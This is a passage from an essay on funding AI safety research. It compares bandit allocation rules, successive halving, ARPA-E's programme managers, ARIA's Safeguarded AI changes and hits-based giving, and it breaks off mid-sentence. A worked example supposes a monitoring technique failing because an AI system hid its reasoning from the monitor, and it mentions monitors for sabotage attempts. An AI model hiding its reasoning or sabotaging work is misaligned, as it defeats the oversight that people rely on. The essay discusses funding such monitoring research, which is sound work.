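An older rule, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is easier to use. The funder draws one possible success rate at random from each project's posterior, funds the project with the highest draw, updates the record and repeats the process. Each project's chance of receiving the next grant therefore equals the probability that it is the best.

Suppose two projects have each attempted four milestones, and the first met three while the second met one. Starting from the same uniform prior as before, there is a 90% chance that the first project has the higher success rate, so it gets the next grant nine times in ten. The weaker project keeps a small chance of recovering, which shrinks as evidence against it builds up.

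### When only the final choice counts

Both rules aim at the highest total reward. That suits a regrantor who makes only small grants, because the work those grants pay for is the whole benefit. But a funder who spends $2.4 million on exploratory grants to choose where a $20 million scale-up grant goes should care mostly about that choice. The funder's problem is best-arm identification, in which the player explores and then picks one arm. The measure of failure is simple regret, which is the average reward of the best arm minus that of the arm picked.

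*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it. A company testing several skin cream formulas cares about the one it will sell, and loses little if volunteers try the others.

They proved that the two aims conflict. Suppose that a rule keeps its regret along the way below a constant times some function ε(*n*), whatever the arms are like. With three or more distinct arms, there is then an ordering of them for which

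expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−*D*ε(*n*))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and *D* is a constant that depends on the arms. For the rules with the lowest regret along the way, ε(*n*) is ln *n*, and the right-hand side becomes (Δ/2) × *n*^(−*D*). Simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of *n*. If the player divides the pulls equally and picks the arm with the best average, it falls exponentially, which is eventually much faster. The reason is that a player who wants high rewards soon almost stops pulling the arms that look weak. If the best arm had an unlucky start, few later pulls are left to correct the mistake.

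This result applies to large numbers of pulls. With a moderate number of pulls and many arms, Bubeck and colleagues found that a reward-seeking rule often made the better final choice too, because dividing the pulls equally used so many of them on plainly bad arms. With few pulls, they could conclude little either way. A funder making a few dozen grants has few pulls, so the theorem gives it good reason to be clear about its aim but little reason to insist on equal grants.

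Villar and colleagues showed the same conflict in simulated clinical trials. In one, each of 148 patients received one of two treatments, which worked 30% and 50% of the time. Power is the chance that the trial ends with statistically significant evidence for the better treatment.

| How the trial assigns patients | Average successes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each treatment | 59 | 81% |
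| Thompson sampling | 65 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 70 | 36% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74 successes, so the Gittins index came close to the maximum. It sent about 129 patients to the better treatment, which left only 19 on the other for comparison. Yet it abandoned the better treatment in fewer than 1% of trials. The index would serve a funder well here if they only have to choose, but it would leave them with much weaker evidence if they must convince a board or other donors. The version of Thompson sampling in these trials, which shifts patients gradually, kept nearly all the statistical power.

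The index also made the weaker treatment look worse than it was. After a run of bad luck, patients stop being assigned to a treatment, so no later results can bring its average back up. If a funder drops projects after early disappointments, those projects' published results are likely to be biased in the same way.

Part of the loss is avoidable. In a trial with four treatments and 423 patients, Villar and colleagues reserved one patient in four for the standard treatment and used the index for the rest. Compared with equal assignment, this raised power from 81% to 93% and successes from 148 to 182. Kuleshov and Precup replayed a trial of treatments for opioid addiction using bandit rules and found that at least 50% more patients would have been treated successfully. The trial would still have identified the best option with high confidence.

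### Successive halving

Rules designed for the final choice usually drop arms in rounds. In successive halving, the funder gives every project the same small grant, drops the worse half, divides the same total among the survivors, and repeats. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) counts it among the best methods available and credits it to Karnin and colleagues in 2013. With eight projects and $2.4 million, it works like this:

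| Round | Projects funded | New money for each | Cost of the round | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $100,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |

The same money would give all eight projects $300,000 each. If a project's results depend only on how much it has spent, the two plans produce identical evidence on the four survivors up to $300,000. The plans can then lead to different choices in only two situations. The project that would have led at $300,000 may have been outside the top four at $100,000, in which case halving has already dropped it. Or the top two projects at $300,000 may change places by $700,000, which only halving would show, because only halving funds them that far.

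The longer final can help a lot when results are noisy. Suppose the true difference between two projects is half the standard error of a result after $100,000 of spending, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the money spent. Comparing the projects after spending $300,000 on each would identify the better one 73% of the time, while spending $700,000 on each would raise that to 83%.

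Halving can drop promising projects that start slowly. An interpretability team may spend its first $100,000 hiring people and building tools, while a team with existing tests has results within a month. The interpretability team has no results at the first review, so halving drops it even if it would have been well ahead at $300,000. Measuring the early results more carefully doesn't help, because they are already accurate but come too soon. A project that needs $500,000 before it shows any results would lose under both plans.

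A funder who suspects this problem can make the first round larger. Eight grants of $200,000 would leave enough to give two finalists $400,000 more each. Each finalist would receive $600,000 in total instead of $700,000, but every project would have twice as long to produce results. That seems worthwhile whenever serious candidates differ a lot in how quickly they produce results.

Finding the best intervention takes far more evidence when the candidates are close. For best-arm identification, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures a problem's difficulty by adding up 1/Δ² for every option except the best, where Δ is how far that option falls short of the best. Halving a gap therefore quadruples its contribution to the total. If the two leading interventions remain almost level after receiving $700,000 each, the funder should probably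 pick one and stop testing, since choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

### Which project to test first

A funder with little staff time may prefer to test projects one at a time and stop on finding something good enough. Martin Weitzman, who helped devise the rule for continuing staged research, also solved this problem. In the model that Weitzman (1979) sets out in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, each option has an unknown reward, and paying a fee reveals it. Each option also has a reservation value *z*, which satisfies

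cost of the test = E[max(reward − *z*, 0)]

An option's reservation value is the reward *z* at which a searcher who already had *z* would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to test the option. The best strategy is to test options in descending order of reservation value and to stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation values of all untested options.

Suppose that two projects each cost 1 to test. The risky one pays 30 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its average is 6. The safe one pays 10 for certain. Their reservation values are

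risky: 1 = 0.2 × (30 − *z*), which gives *z* = 25

safe: 1 = 10 − *z*, which gives *z* = 9

The funder should test the risky project first, although its average is lower. If it returns 30, the funder stops. Otherwise the funder tests the safe project and takes 10. The expected result is −1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 12.2. Starting with the safe project gives 12, because the risky test is still worth its fee after the safe project returns 10, so the funder always pays for both tests. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) repeats a more striking example of Weitzman's, in which the option that should be tested second has a higher average, a lower cost, a higher minimum and less variance than the first.

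Testing the risky project first is the right order, but it gains only 0.2 here, which is the fee for the safe test multiplied by the one-in-five chance of avoiding that test. The time saved could matter more. If each test takes six months, this order saves six months in one case out of five.

Weitzman's model also requires testing an option before taking it, but a funder can scale the safe project untested, since there is nothing to learn about it. Testing only the risky project and falling back on the safe one gives 13, which is better than either order of testing. The model further assumes that only the best reward counts. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that the rule does not cover cases in which the payoff depends on everything found, such as when a funder plans to scale three projects out of eight. A funder can still ask which result would make the other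 tests unnecessary.

### What happened when people tried these rules

Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, adapted Thompson sampling for organisations that want to find the best of several programmes and then scale it. Their method, exploration sampling, gives a programme with probability *p* of being the best a share of the next wave in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). If three programmes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their shares are about 44%, 39% and 17%. The leading programme never gets more than half, which leaves more money for testing the next-best ones.

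They treated the average outcomes from three published experiments in development economics as the true averages and simulated each experiment 100,000 times. Every rule used the same total number of participants. The table shows the share of runs in which each rule chose the best treatment.

| Simulated experiment | Equal split | Exploration sampling, 2 waves | Exploration sampling, 10 waves | Thompson sampling, 10 waves |
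|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments well apart | 93% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Two leaders close together | 75% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Several leaders close together | 53% | 57% | 59% | 59% |

Adapting the allocation helped every time, though only slightly when the leading options were close. Thompson sampling also beat the equal split, even though it is designed to maximise rewards collected along the way. This agrees with what Bubeck and colleagues found for moderate numbers of pulls.

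The field test was with an organisation now called PxD, which gives farming advice by phone and wanted to find the best way to enrol rice farmers. PxD's *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice* gives the location as the Indian state of Odisha. In June 2019 PxD began calling 10,000 numbers in 17 waves, usually one wave every other day, to compare six combinations of call time and text message. It used one method, calling at 10 am an hour after a text, for 3,931 of the calls, with a completion rate of 19.3%. It used the worst method for 366. Overall, 18.0% of calls succeeded, compared with an estimated 17.2% if the calls had been split equally.

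The test showed that the approach is practical, but PxD did not run an equal-split experiment alongside it, so the comparison between the two relies on estimates. After 10,000 calls, there was still about a one in four chance that another method was better than the leading one. Few grant programmes will ever get that much data, or get it that quickly.

Kasy and Sautmann also published a theorem about how fast the errors of exploration sampling shrink, but part of it was wrong. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (Ariu, Kato and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the claim that the regret of the final choice falls at the best possible rate, and a corrected proof that about half the observations end up on the best treatment. The simulations do not depend on the theorem, so the practical case for the method still holds, but the best possible rate is no longer guaranteed.

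Research itself makes a closer comparison with grantmaking than phone calls do. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system in which AI agents propose research plans, run experiments and decide which line of work to pursue next. All of this draws on one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The system chooses among branches that it has already tried with probabilities proportional to

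(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 ÷ (share of the budget remaining), up to a maximum of 10

If two branches have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the better one gets two-thirds of the attempts at the start, when α is 1, and 94% when a quarter of the budget is left and α is 4. Much like successive halving, the system therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the leaders later, but it doesn't permanently drop half the candidates at each step.

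Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others on eight tasks in AI research and code optimisation, keeping the rest of the system the same. It scored 0.598 on average, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the highest-scoring branch, 0.551 for a standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried branches, and 0.546 for random choice. Each average is based on one run per task.

In a repeat on six tasks with a smaller model, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537 over three runs per task. The alternatives, with two runs each, kept α fixed throughout the search. Random choice averaged 0.502, strong concentration on the leaders 0.507, and a moderate setting 0.452. There is no obvious reason for the moderate setting to do worse than both extremes, so chance may have strongly affected the ranking. Random choice was clearly the best rule on one task. The experiments give some support to exploring early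 and concentrating late, but they do not establish how much a funder would gain from doing so.

### How well grants fit the model

None of these rules can rank projects whose results are measured on different scales, so a funder needs a shared measure before using any of them. The rules also work poorly when a project's value lies in a small chance of enormous success, because its average early results are weak evidence of that value. Even if both problems were solved, grants would differ from slot machines in several ways.

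Grants come in few rounds, but a funder can get most of the benefit of many rounds from a single well-timed review. In Kasy and Sautmann's simulations, two waves achieved roughly two-thirds or more of the reduction in regret that ten waves did. However, each of those waves contained at least 500 people, whereas a grant round may have only one team per intervention, and that team's success could depend more on its leader than on the idea.

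Staged funding is also slower. If each round of successive halving takes nine months, the final choice comes after three rounds, or 27 months. Eight grants of $300,000 run in parallel might finish in a year. For anyone who expects powerful AI soon, the delay could outweigh the benefit of a better final choice.

Funders can shorten the wait by using an early measure, but this can make slow-acting projects look like failures. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) analyses a trial by Caria and colleagues that offered people cash, information or a nudge to help them find work, and included a control group. The trial steered its 3,709 participants towards the treatments with the best record of wage employment after six weeks, so a treatment that took three months to work would have seemed ineffective. To avoid giving up on any option too soon, Caria and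 colleagues used tempered Thompson sampling, which keeps a minimum probability of assigning participants to each option. A funder could do the same by reserving part of each round for projects with weak early results.

The Gittins index still applies when a team improves as it spends money, if the funder knows how likely each improvement is, but not when projects change while unfunded. A safety technique may become obsolete when developers change how they build models, and a team without money may break up, so the funder cannot return to it. Mathematicians call such projects restless arms. For some restless problems no index exists, and where one does, following it may not be optimal. Dropping a good team by mistake is worse than the standard model suggests, which is a reason for caution at the first cut.

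Finally, a result from one project is often evidence about others. If a monitoring technique fails because models can hide their reasoning, the funder should also lower its estimate of every other technique that relies on reading that reasoning, but the Gittins index would leave those techniques' scores unchanged.

A funder can also learn about a project without being its main backer, by paying for an outside evaluation or reading another donor's results. In *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) model an investor who backs one of two independent projects and separately chooses which to investigate. They mention charitable giving as a case where paying for something often reveals little about its value. No index like Gittins's gives the best policy in their model, because the value of studying one project depends on the prospects of the other. When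 one project is much more likely to succeed, it can be better to investigate the weaker one, since news about it may be more likely to change the investor's choice. To work out which news could change that choice, a funder needs to know how the projects relate to one another, which a table of past results does not show.

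## The case for trusting programme managers

People who have worked in a field for years often know how its projects affect one another, and that knowledge is hard to write into a rule. Those who favour programme managers would leave funding decisions to an expert with that knowledge, who would consider scores and milestones but not be bound by them.

### How the ARPA model works

The usual example is DARPA, the American defence research agency, which hires scientists and engineers for short periods as programme managers and lets them decide what to fund. They may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it. Most research on DARPA is qualitative. Better data exist for ARPA-E, a newer Department of Energy agency that follows the same model and made its first grants in 2009. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes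 how ARPA-E works and tests how its managers use their freedom.

ARPA-E's managers, whom the agency calls programme directors, serve three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a technical target. One programme, launched in 2010, sought electric-car batteries that would cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. The target did not specify a method, and the manager funded work on new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium.

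Applicants first send a short concept paper. Outside experts review it, and ARPA-E encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. Another set of experts scores and comments on the full proposals, the applicants reply, and the manager recommends which to fund. The head of the agency makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the recommendation.

Defenders of this system argue that panels are bad at funding unusual ideas. If a panel ranks proposals by average score, one that excites a single expert and annoys two others will lose to one that all three find fairly good. Goldstein and Kearney cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers systematically gave lower scores to more novel proposals. A manager can overrule the reviewers. A manager also sees the whole programme, while each reviewer sees only a few proposals, and so can fund several routes to the target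 instead of several versions of the most popular one. Short terms are supposed to encourage boldness, since a manager with no long career at the agency has less reason to avoid risk.

Short terms also make it harder to hold managers to account. The ARPA-E projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied ran for 2.7 years on average, so a project that starts a year into a manager's three-year term will usually finish after the manager has left, unless the agency renews the appointment.

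### What a manager can learn from a missed milestone

Managers also follow projects after choosing them. A scored progress report might show a funder that a team missed its milestone. A manager who visits the team, looks at the raw results and talks to the junior staff has a good chance of finding out why, which can matter more than the miss itself.

Intervention B from the first example is an untried monitoring technique with a 25% chance of working. The funder should scale it only if that chance rises above 30%. Suppose B's team misses its first milestone. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how often this would happen, and why, if the technique works and if it does not.

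| What the funder learns | Chance of this if B works | Chance of this if B does not work | Chance that B works, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team missed the milestone | 50% | 90% | 16% |
| It missed because its test data were mislabelled | 45% | 30% | 33% |
| It missed because the AI system hid its reasoning from the monitor | 5% | 60% | 3% |

A funder who knows only about the miss should drop B, but one who also knows that bad data caused it should scale B, because a technique that doesn't work would more often have failed for the deeper reason. The visit is valuable here because it lets the funder tell which of the two caused the miss.

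However, the team has a strong incentive to blame the data. A manager who designed the programme, picked the team and has visited it four times may be too ready to agree. Close contact gives a manager better information but makes them less independent. If the manager accepts the harmless explanation whether or not it is true, the funder will scale B after a miss that should have lowered B's chance of working to 16%. The funder can protect against this by having someone with no stake in the project check the explanation, in this case by relabelling a sample of the data.

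### Which proposals ARPA-E's managers chose

ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers for every full proposal but lets its programme managers ignore them. This allowed Goldstein and Kearney to compare the projects managers chose with those a panel would have chosen. They collected 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, leaving out open competitions in which several managers shared the decision. The average funding request was $2.8 million, and proposals had an average of three reviews. Reviewers gave marks from 1 to 5 for impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The managers selected 31% of the proposals.

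Goldstein and Kearney called a project "promoted" if the programme manager had selected it although it ranked outside the top n proposals by score, where n was the number selected in that programme. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted when they ranked proposals by average score, 52% when they used the lowest score and 47% when they used the highest.

Managers who ignored everything the reviewers valued would have promoted about 69% of their projects, so the actual managers' choices were related to the average scores, but only loosely. One extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the managers had simply funded the top scorers.

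Managers also tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with the same average that scored 3 from everybody. That estimate was no longer statistically significant when they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Their more robust finding was that a high score from at least one reviewer helped a proposal, while a low score from another did little harm once they accounted for the high score.

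Some managers told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Of 15 words that might indicate how reviewers saw a proposal's risk or originality, only "creative" clearly predicted selection after controlling for the average score. "Novel", "risky" and "ambitious" did not. If one in three reviewers used "creative", the proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, so this is weak evidence of what managers like.

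Scores for technical merit and impact predicted which proposals ARPA-E programme managers selected, but scores for qualifications and management had little or no connection with their choices. AI safety regrantors, who have similar freedom, mostly explain their grants by the people involved. This may be because their grants are smaller. A regrantor with $15,000 to give often has little more than a person and a rough idea to judge, while an ARPA-E manager has a detailed plan, a budget and three expert reviews.

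### Why equal results do not settle the matter

If managers have good judgement, the projects they promote should not do badly. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with the other funded projects, controlling for programme, organisation type and award size. "Market engagement" includes private investment, a government partnership, a new company or a product on sale. The table defines promotion by average score.

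| Early result | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | 7.6 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | 11.6 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 points | 8.5 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 points | 7.1 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 points | 7.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the standard errors are large, so the true difference in patent applications could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better. Projects promoted despite a low score from their harshest critic were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, a statistically significant difference. With 15 comparisons in all, one such result could easily be due to chance.

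Even exactly equal success rates for promoted projects and the rest would fit both good and bad judgement by the manager. Suppose that a manager funds 20 projects, ten of them promoted, and four in each group succeed, making eight successes. A panel would have funded the ten that were not promoted and ten other high scorers, which the manager rejected. If two of the rejected proposals would have succeeded, the panel would have had six successes, so the manager's discretion added two. If six would have succeeded, the panel would have had ten, so discretion reduced the total by two. The data on the 20 funded projects are identical in both cases. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge that they could not observe what became of the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected.

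Equal averages could also mean that neither reviewers' scores nor managers' hunches predict success, in which case a lottery would do as well as either. But if the scores do predict success, a manager who finds low-scoring projects that do as well as high-scoring ones must know something the reviewers missed.

Early publications and patents also don't measure what ARPA-E was set up to achieve, a transformation of the energy system. A manager who backs divisive proposals is hoping for a few enormous successes, and could do much better than a panel over 20 years even if the average results after five years are the same or worse. This defence is reasonable but convenient, because it delays any test of the manager's judgement for decades. AI safety funders who expect powerful AI soon cannot wait that long to find out which managers were good.

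A 2017 National Academies assessment was more favourable to ARPA-E as a whole, and concluded that its managers' independence was essential to its success. The assessment is not separate support for Goldstein and Kearney, because their analysis began as consulting work for it. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

Goldstein and Kearney also cite research by Goldstein and others that found strong results in patents and publications compared with other Department of Energy funding. Goldstein and another group of colleagues (2020) followed start-ups and found that those with ARPA-E support were more innovative than other clean-technology start-ups, but might still face a gap in investment. These comparisons combine the effects of the managers' choices, the money and the help that came with it, so they support the agency's overall approach better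 than any one part of it. The possible gap in investment also suggests that a good early grant may not bring in the money to scale.

### How ARIA changed course on Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British agency, gives its managers similar freedom, and one of them used it to cancel a large AI safety grant. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The idea was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what other AI systems proposed to do against a mathematical model of the world and a set of safety requirements. One part of the programme would build tools for writing such models, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in fields such as energy and transport.

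Dalrymple's team planned to fund the AI training in two stages. ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams. In each team, one or two people would spend three and a half months writing a research plan and a design for a new nonprofit. ARIA planned to then give £18 million to a single organisation, but warned that it might fund nobody in this second stage. It hoped the first stage would make the large award less risky.

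ARIA opened the second phase in June 2025, after funding "a handful" of first-phase teams. Anyone could apply, including teams without a first-phase grant. Applicants could write up to 10 pages answering questions about the research and up to 40 about the organisation. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources. The deadline was 1 October.

Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no one. The agency's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop, and the chief executive also agreed. Dalrymple gave this account in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November, and admitted that stopping so late had not seemed possible until a colleague suggested it. A manager can therefore overlook the option of ending a competition,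 even with full authority to do so.

The deciding information was the general progress of AI. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found the same trend across the last four or five models. Dalrymple now expected many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop to appear soon in ordinary models anyway. A team dedicated to them was therefore worth much less than when the programme began.

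Nothing in Dalrymple's account came from the first-phase teams. Their grants had paid for plans, not experiments, so the plans could show which team had thought hardest about security, governance and hiring, but not whether any team's method worked. The most relevant item in the application was a question about how the team's measures of progress would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. If that was the main uncertainty, ARIA could have commissioned a few forecasts of it for much less than £1 million.

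Staging still helped because it delayed the large commitment until the news had arrived. If ARIA had awarded the £18 million in April, it would have had to break up a new organisation to get the money back. ARIA could have waited without spending anything, but it would then have had no teams with plans ready if AI progress had been slower. The £1 million is best seen as the price of being ready to move quickly. The case is good evidence for keeping the right to stop and for having a manager who follows the field closely enough to use it, but it doesn't show that small grants reveal which projects deserve large ones.

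Dalrymple's forecast has some support. ARIA's later call for proposals cites a benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks in which AI models had to write software and prove mathematically that it met its specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language designed for such proofs, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The cancelled work also covered modelling physical systems and training controllers for them, which this benchmark does not test. ARIA never made the £18 million award, so nobody will know what the funded team would have added.

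The programme kept changing. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became its manager. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to a more ambitious version of the tools. She adds that the direction also changed because international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

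ARIA also dropped a planned second round of grants for applications in physical systems and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. It was again responding to events outside the programme, as AI progress had undermined the hope that developers would keep high-risk models from general release. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress, so early results could lead to more money for at least those teams.

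The new call will give the manager much more evidence from the projects themselves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), dated 20 May, set aside £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" will each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security software and prove mathematically that it has certain properties. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a piece of software for six weeks, and an independent "red team" then tries to break it for one week. In the last week, the blue team reviews the attack and agrees a new target with ARIA.

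This arrangement deals with the main weakness of the cancelled competition. A successful attack provides evidence about the software that no plan could have supplied, and the red team has to document it well enough for others to reproduce it. The manager then discusses with the blue team why the software failed. If AI progress makes a target too easy or irrelevant, the blue team can replace it within two months. The cycles don't by themselves show whether £3 million was better spent on one blue team than on another, since each attempts a different target. By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the teams from the first round and was taking further blue-team applications in quarterly batches.

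### How far to trust expert judgement

The obvious objection is that experts may be poor judges of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do, and also measured how well the researchers agreed with one another.

An AI model wrote three research proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Baig and colleagues then recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them rated each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the proposals again. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

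Before the discussions, researchers who compared two proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers were strongly confident in their judgement after the discussion, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Such judgements made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons. The final test used only strongly confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Across its 92 pairs, researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

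These figures weaken the case for panels as much as the case for relying on a single expert. If three reviewers agree no more often than chance, their average score contains little information, and an ARPA-E manager who ignores it loses little. Low agreement mainly implies that the choice of manager matters a great deal, since two equally qualified managers could read the same proposals and fund quite different programmes. Appointing several managers with separate budgets would reduce the risk of relying on one person's opinions.

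Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A careful manager with time to ask questions should avoid most of these mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. More care will not remove these disagreements. Experiments could settle some of the factual ones, so they are a good place to look for pilots worth funding.

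*TASTE* is a harsh test of judgement in some respects. The same AI system wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out the weak ones, so they probably differed less than real applications do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A programme manager may spend months on a field before choosing anything, and can call the applicants.

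In another respect the test is too lenient, because it measures agreement and not accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the 77% is how often experts agreed on the clearest cases. They could all be wrong, particularly about the unusual ideas that the ARPA model is meant to save from rejection.

AI models did worse than the researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from chance. The models did worse partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but nothing in these results suggests that a funder short of good managers could leave the choice of projects to an AI system.

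### When active management is worth the effort

AI safety funders can also copy only part of the ARPA model. Passive grantmakers choose among the applications they receive and mostly leave the winners alone, while active grantmakers decide what work the field needs, look for people to do it and stay involved. Regrantors have an ARPA manager's freedom to choose, but they usually have no technical target and no programme of related projects to compare.

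Active management uses a lot of staff time. If ARIA funds three to six blue teams for all eight cycles its timetable allows, its staff will hold 24 to 48 reviews, and for each one they must understand a red-team report and approve a new target. That much work is reasonable for a grant of about £3 million but far too much for one of $15,000. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct nearly as much money in the first year as ARPA-E's battery programme had in total ($35 million), so its staff could not follow every grant as closely without giving away less money or hiring more people. They could still closely follow the few exploratory grants that might lead to a very large one.

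The other objection to active management is that the funder may choose the wrong target. The US Air Force's open competitions worked better than its narrow ones, which suggests that applicants often know more than the funder about what is worth doing. ARPA-E's battery target was less restrictive than a narrow topic because it set the required cost and performance but let applicants choose the chemistry. An AI safety manager could similarly ask for a monitor that catches a given share of sabotage attempts at an acceptable cost, and let applicants decide how it works. A mistaken target does more damage when one funder supplies most of a field's money, because researchers who disagree with the target have few other places to apply.

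## The case for committing large sums early

Some funders think AI safety has too little time for pilots and close management. They would give a strong team several years of funding at once, without first testing its plan on a small scale. They also doubt they would learn much from a trial. A pilot may lead them to reject the projects that would have achieved the most, a short grant may not attract the right people, and some research may produce few useful results until it is done on a large scale.

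### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for funding projects without much evidence, writing for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes account for most of the good done. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many deaths on average as one certain to prevent 500. A funder should therefore accept projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, if success would do enough good. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

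Staged funding also suits projects with a small chance of a large return, so this is not yet an argument against pilots. But Karnofsky added that hits are hard to recognise. The ideal hit would have little clear evidence behind it at first, and most people who heard of it would be sceptical.

Suppose a funder has 20 projects, each costing 10 to scale. One in 20 is a hit worth 400 and the rest achieve nothing, so funding them all untested gains 200 on average. A pilot costs 1 per project and wrongly passes 20% of the failures. If it passes 80% of the hits, the funder gains 254 by scaling only the projects that pass. If it passes only half of the hits, because they look unpromising at first, the gain drops to 137. Projects that fail this less accurate pilot are still worth more on average than they cost to scale, so the funder should skip the pilot and scale all 20.

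That result depends on the projects being good enough to fund untested. If only one in 50 were a hit, funding all 20 would lose 40, and even the poor pilot would turn that into a gain of about 19. The hits-based case against pilots is therefore strongest for projects that already look worthwhile, and it holds only if pilots miss a large share of the hits. Karnofsky's historical examples are all successes, so they can't show how often pilots miss hits, and he acknowledged possible survivorship bias in a footnote. A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, later offered $1,500 for a study to find out.

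Karnofsky's argument also supports funding without evidence more than it supports large first grants. He hoped many people would pursue ideas that excited them, and that the better ideas would gain support as they proved their value. Many small grants would serve that purpose well.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving went much further in 2026 with a grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, leads it. Other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, the research group that began with $143,200 from Manifund regrantors. Before people train a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants to have theory and experiments that would give them good reason to expect it to be safe. It admits that all of its several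 lines of research could fail.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the $160 million grant as its largest ever for AI safety and as an example of its wish to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on both hiring success and compute needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

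The announced conditions concern Resolution's capacity to spend the money, not its research findings. They protect Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use. They offer much less protection against a research plan that doesn't work, because an organisation that pays well and has a famous leader could probably hire on schedule either way. Successful hiring is therefore weak evidence that the plan works. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, though it may be slightly higher because experienced researchers are likely to avoid a plan they think hopeless.

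Funding conditions based on findings would have been awkward to write. Resolution's stated aim is to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard, so a clear negative result would count as a success. Tying Coefficient's $52 million to positive results would have given the team a reason to play down obstacles. A better condition might have been that the team settle a question, whatever the answer.

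Resolution gives several reasons for needing scale:

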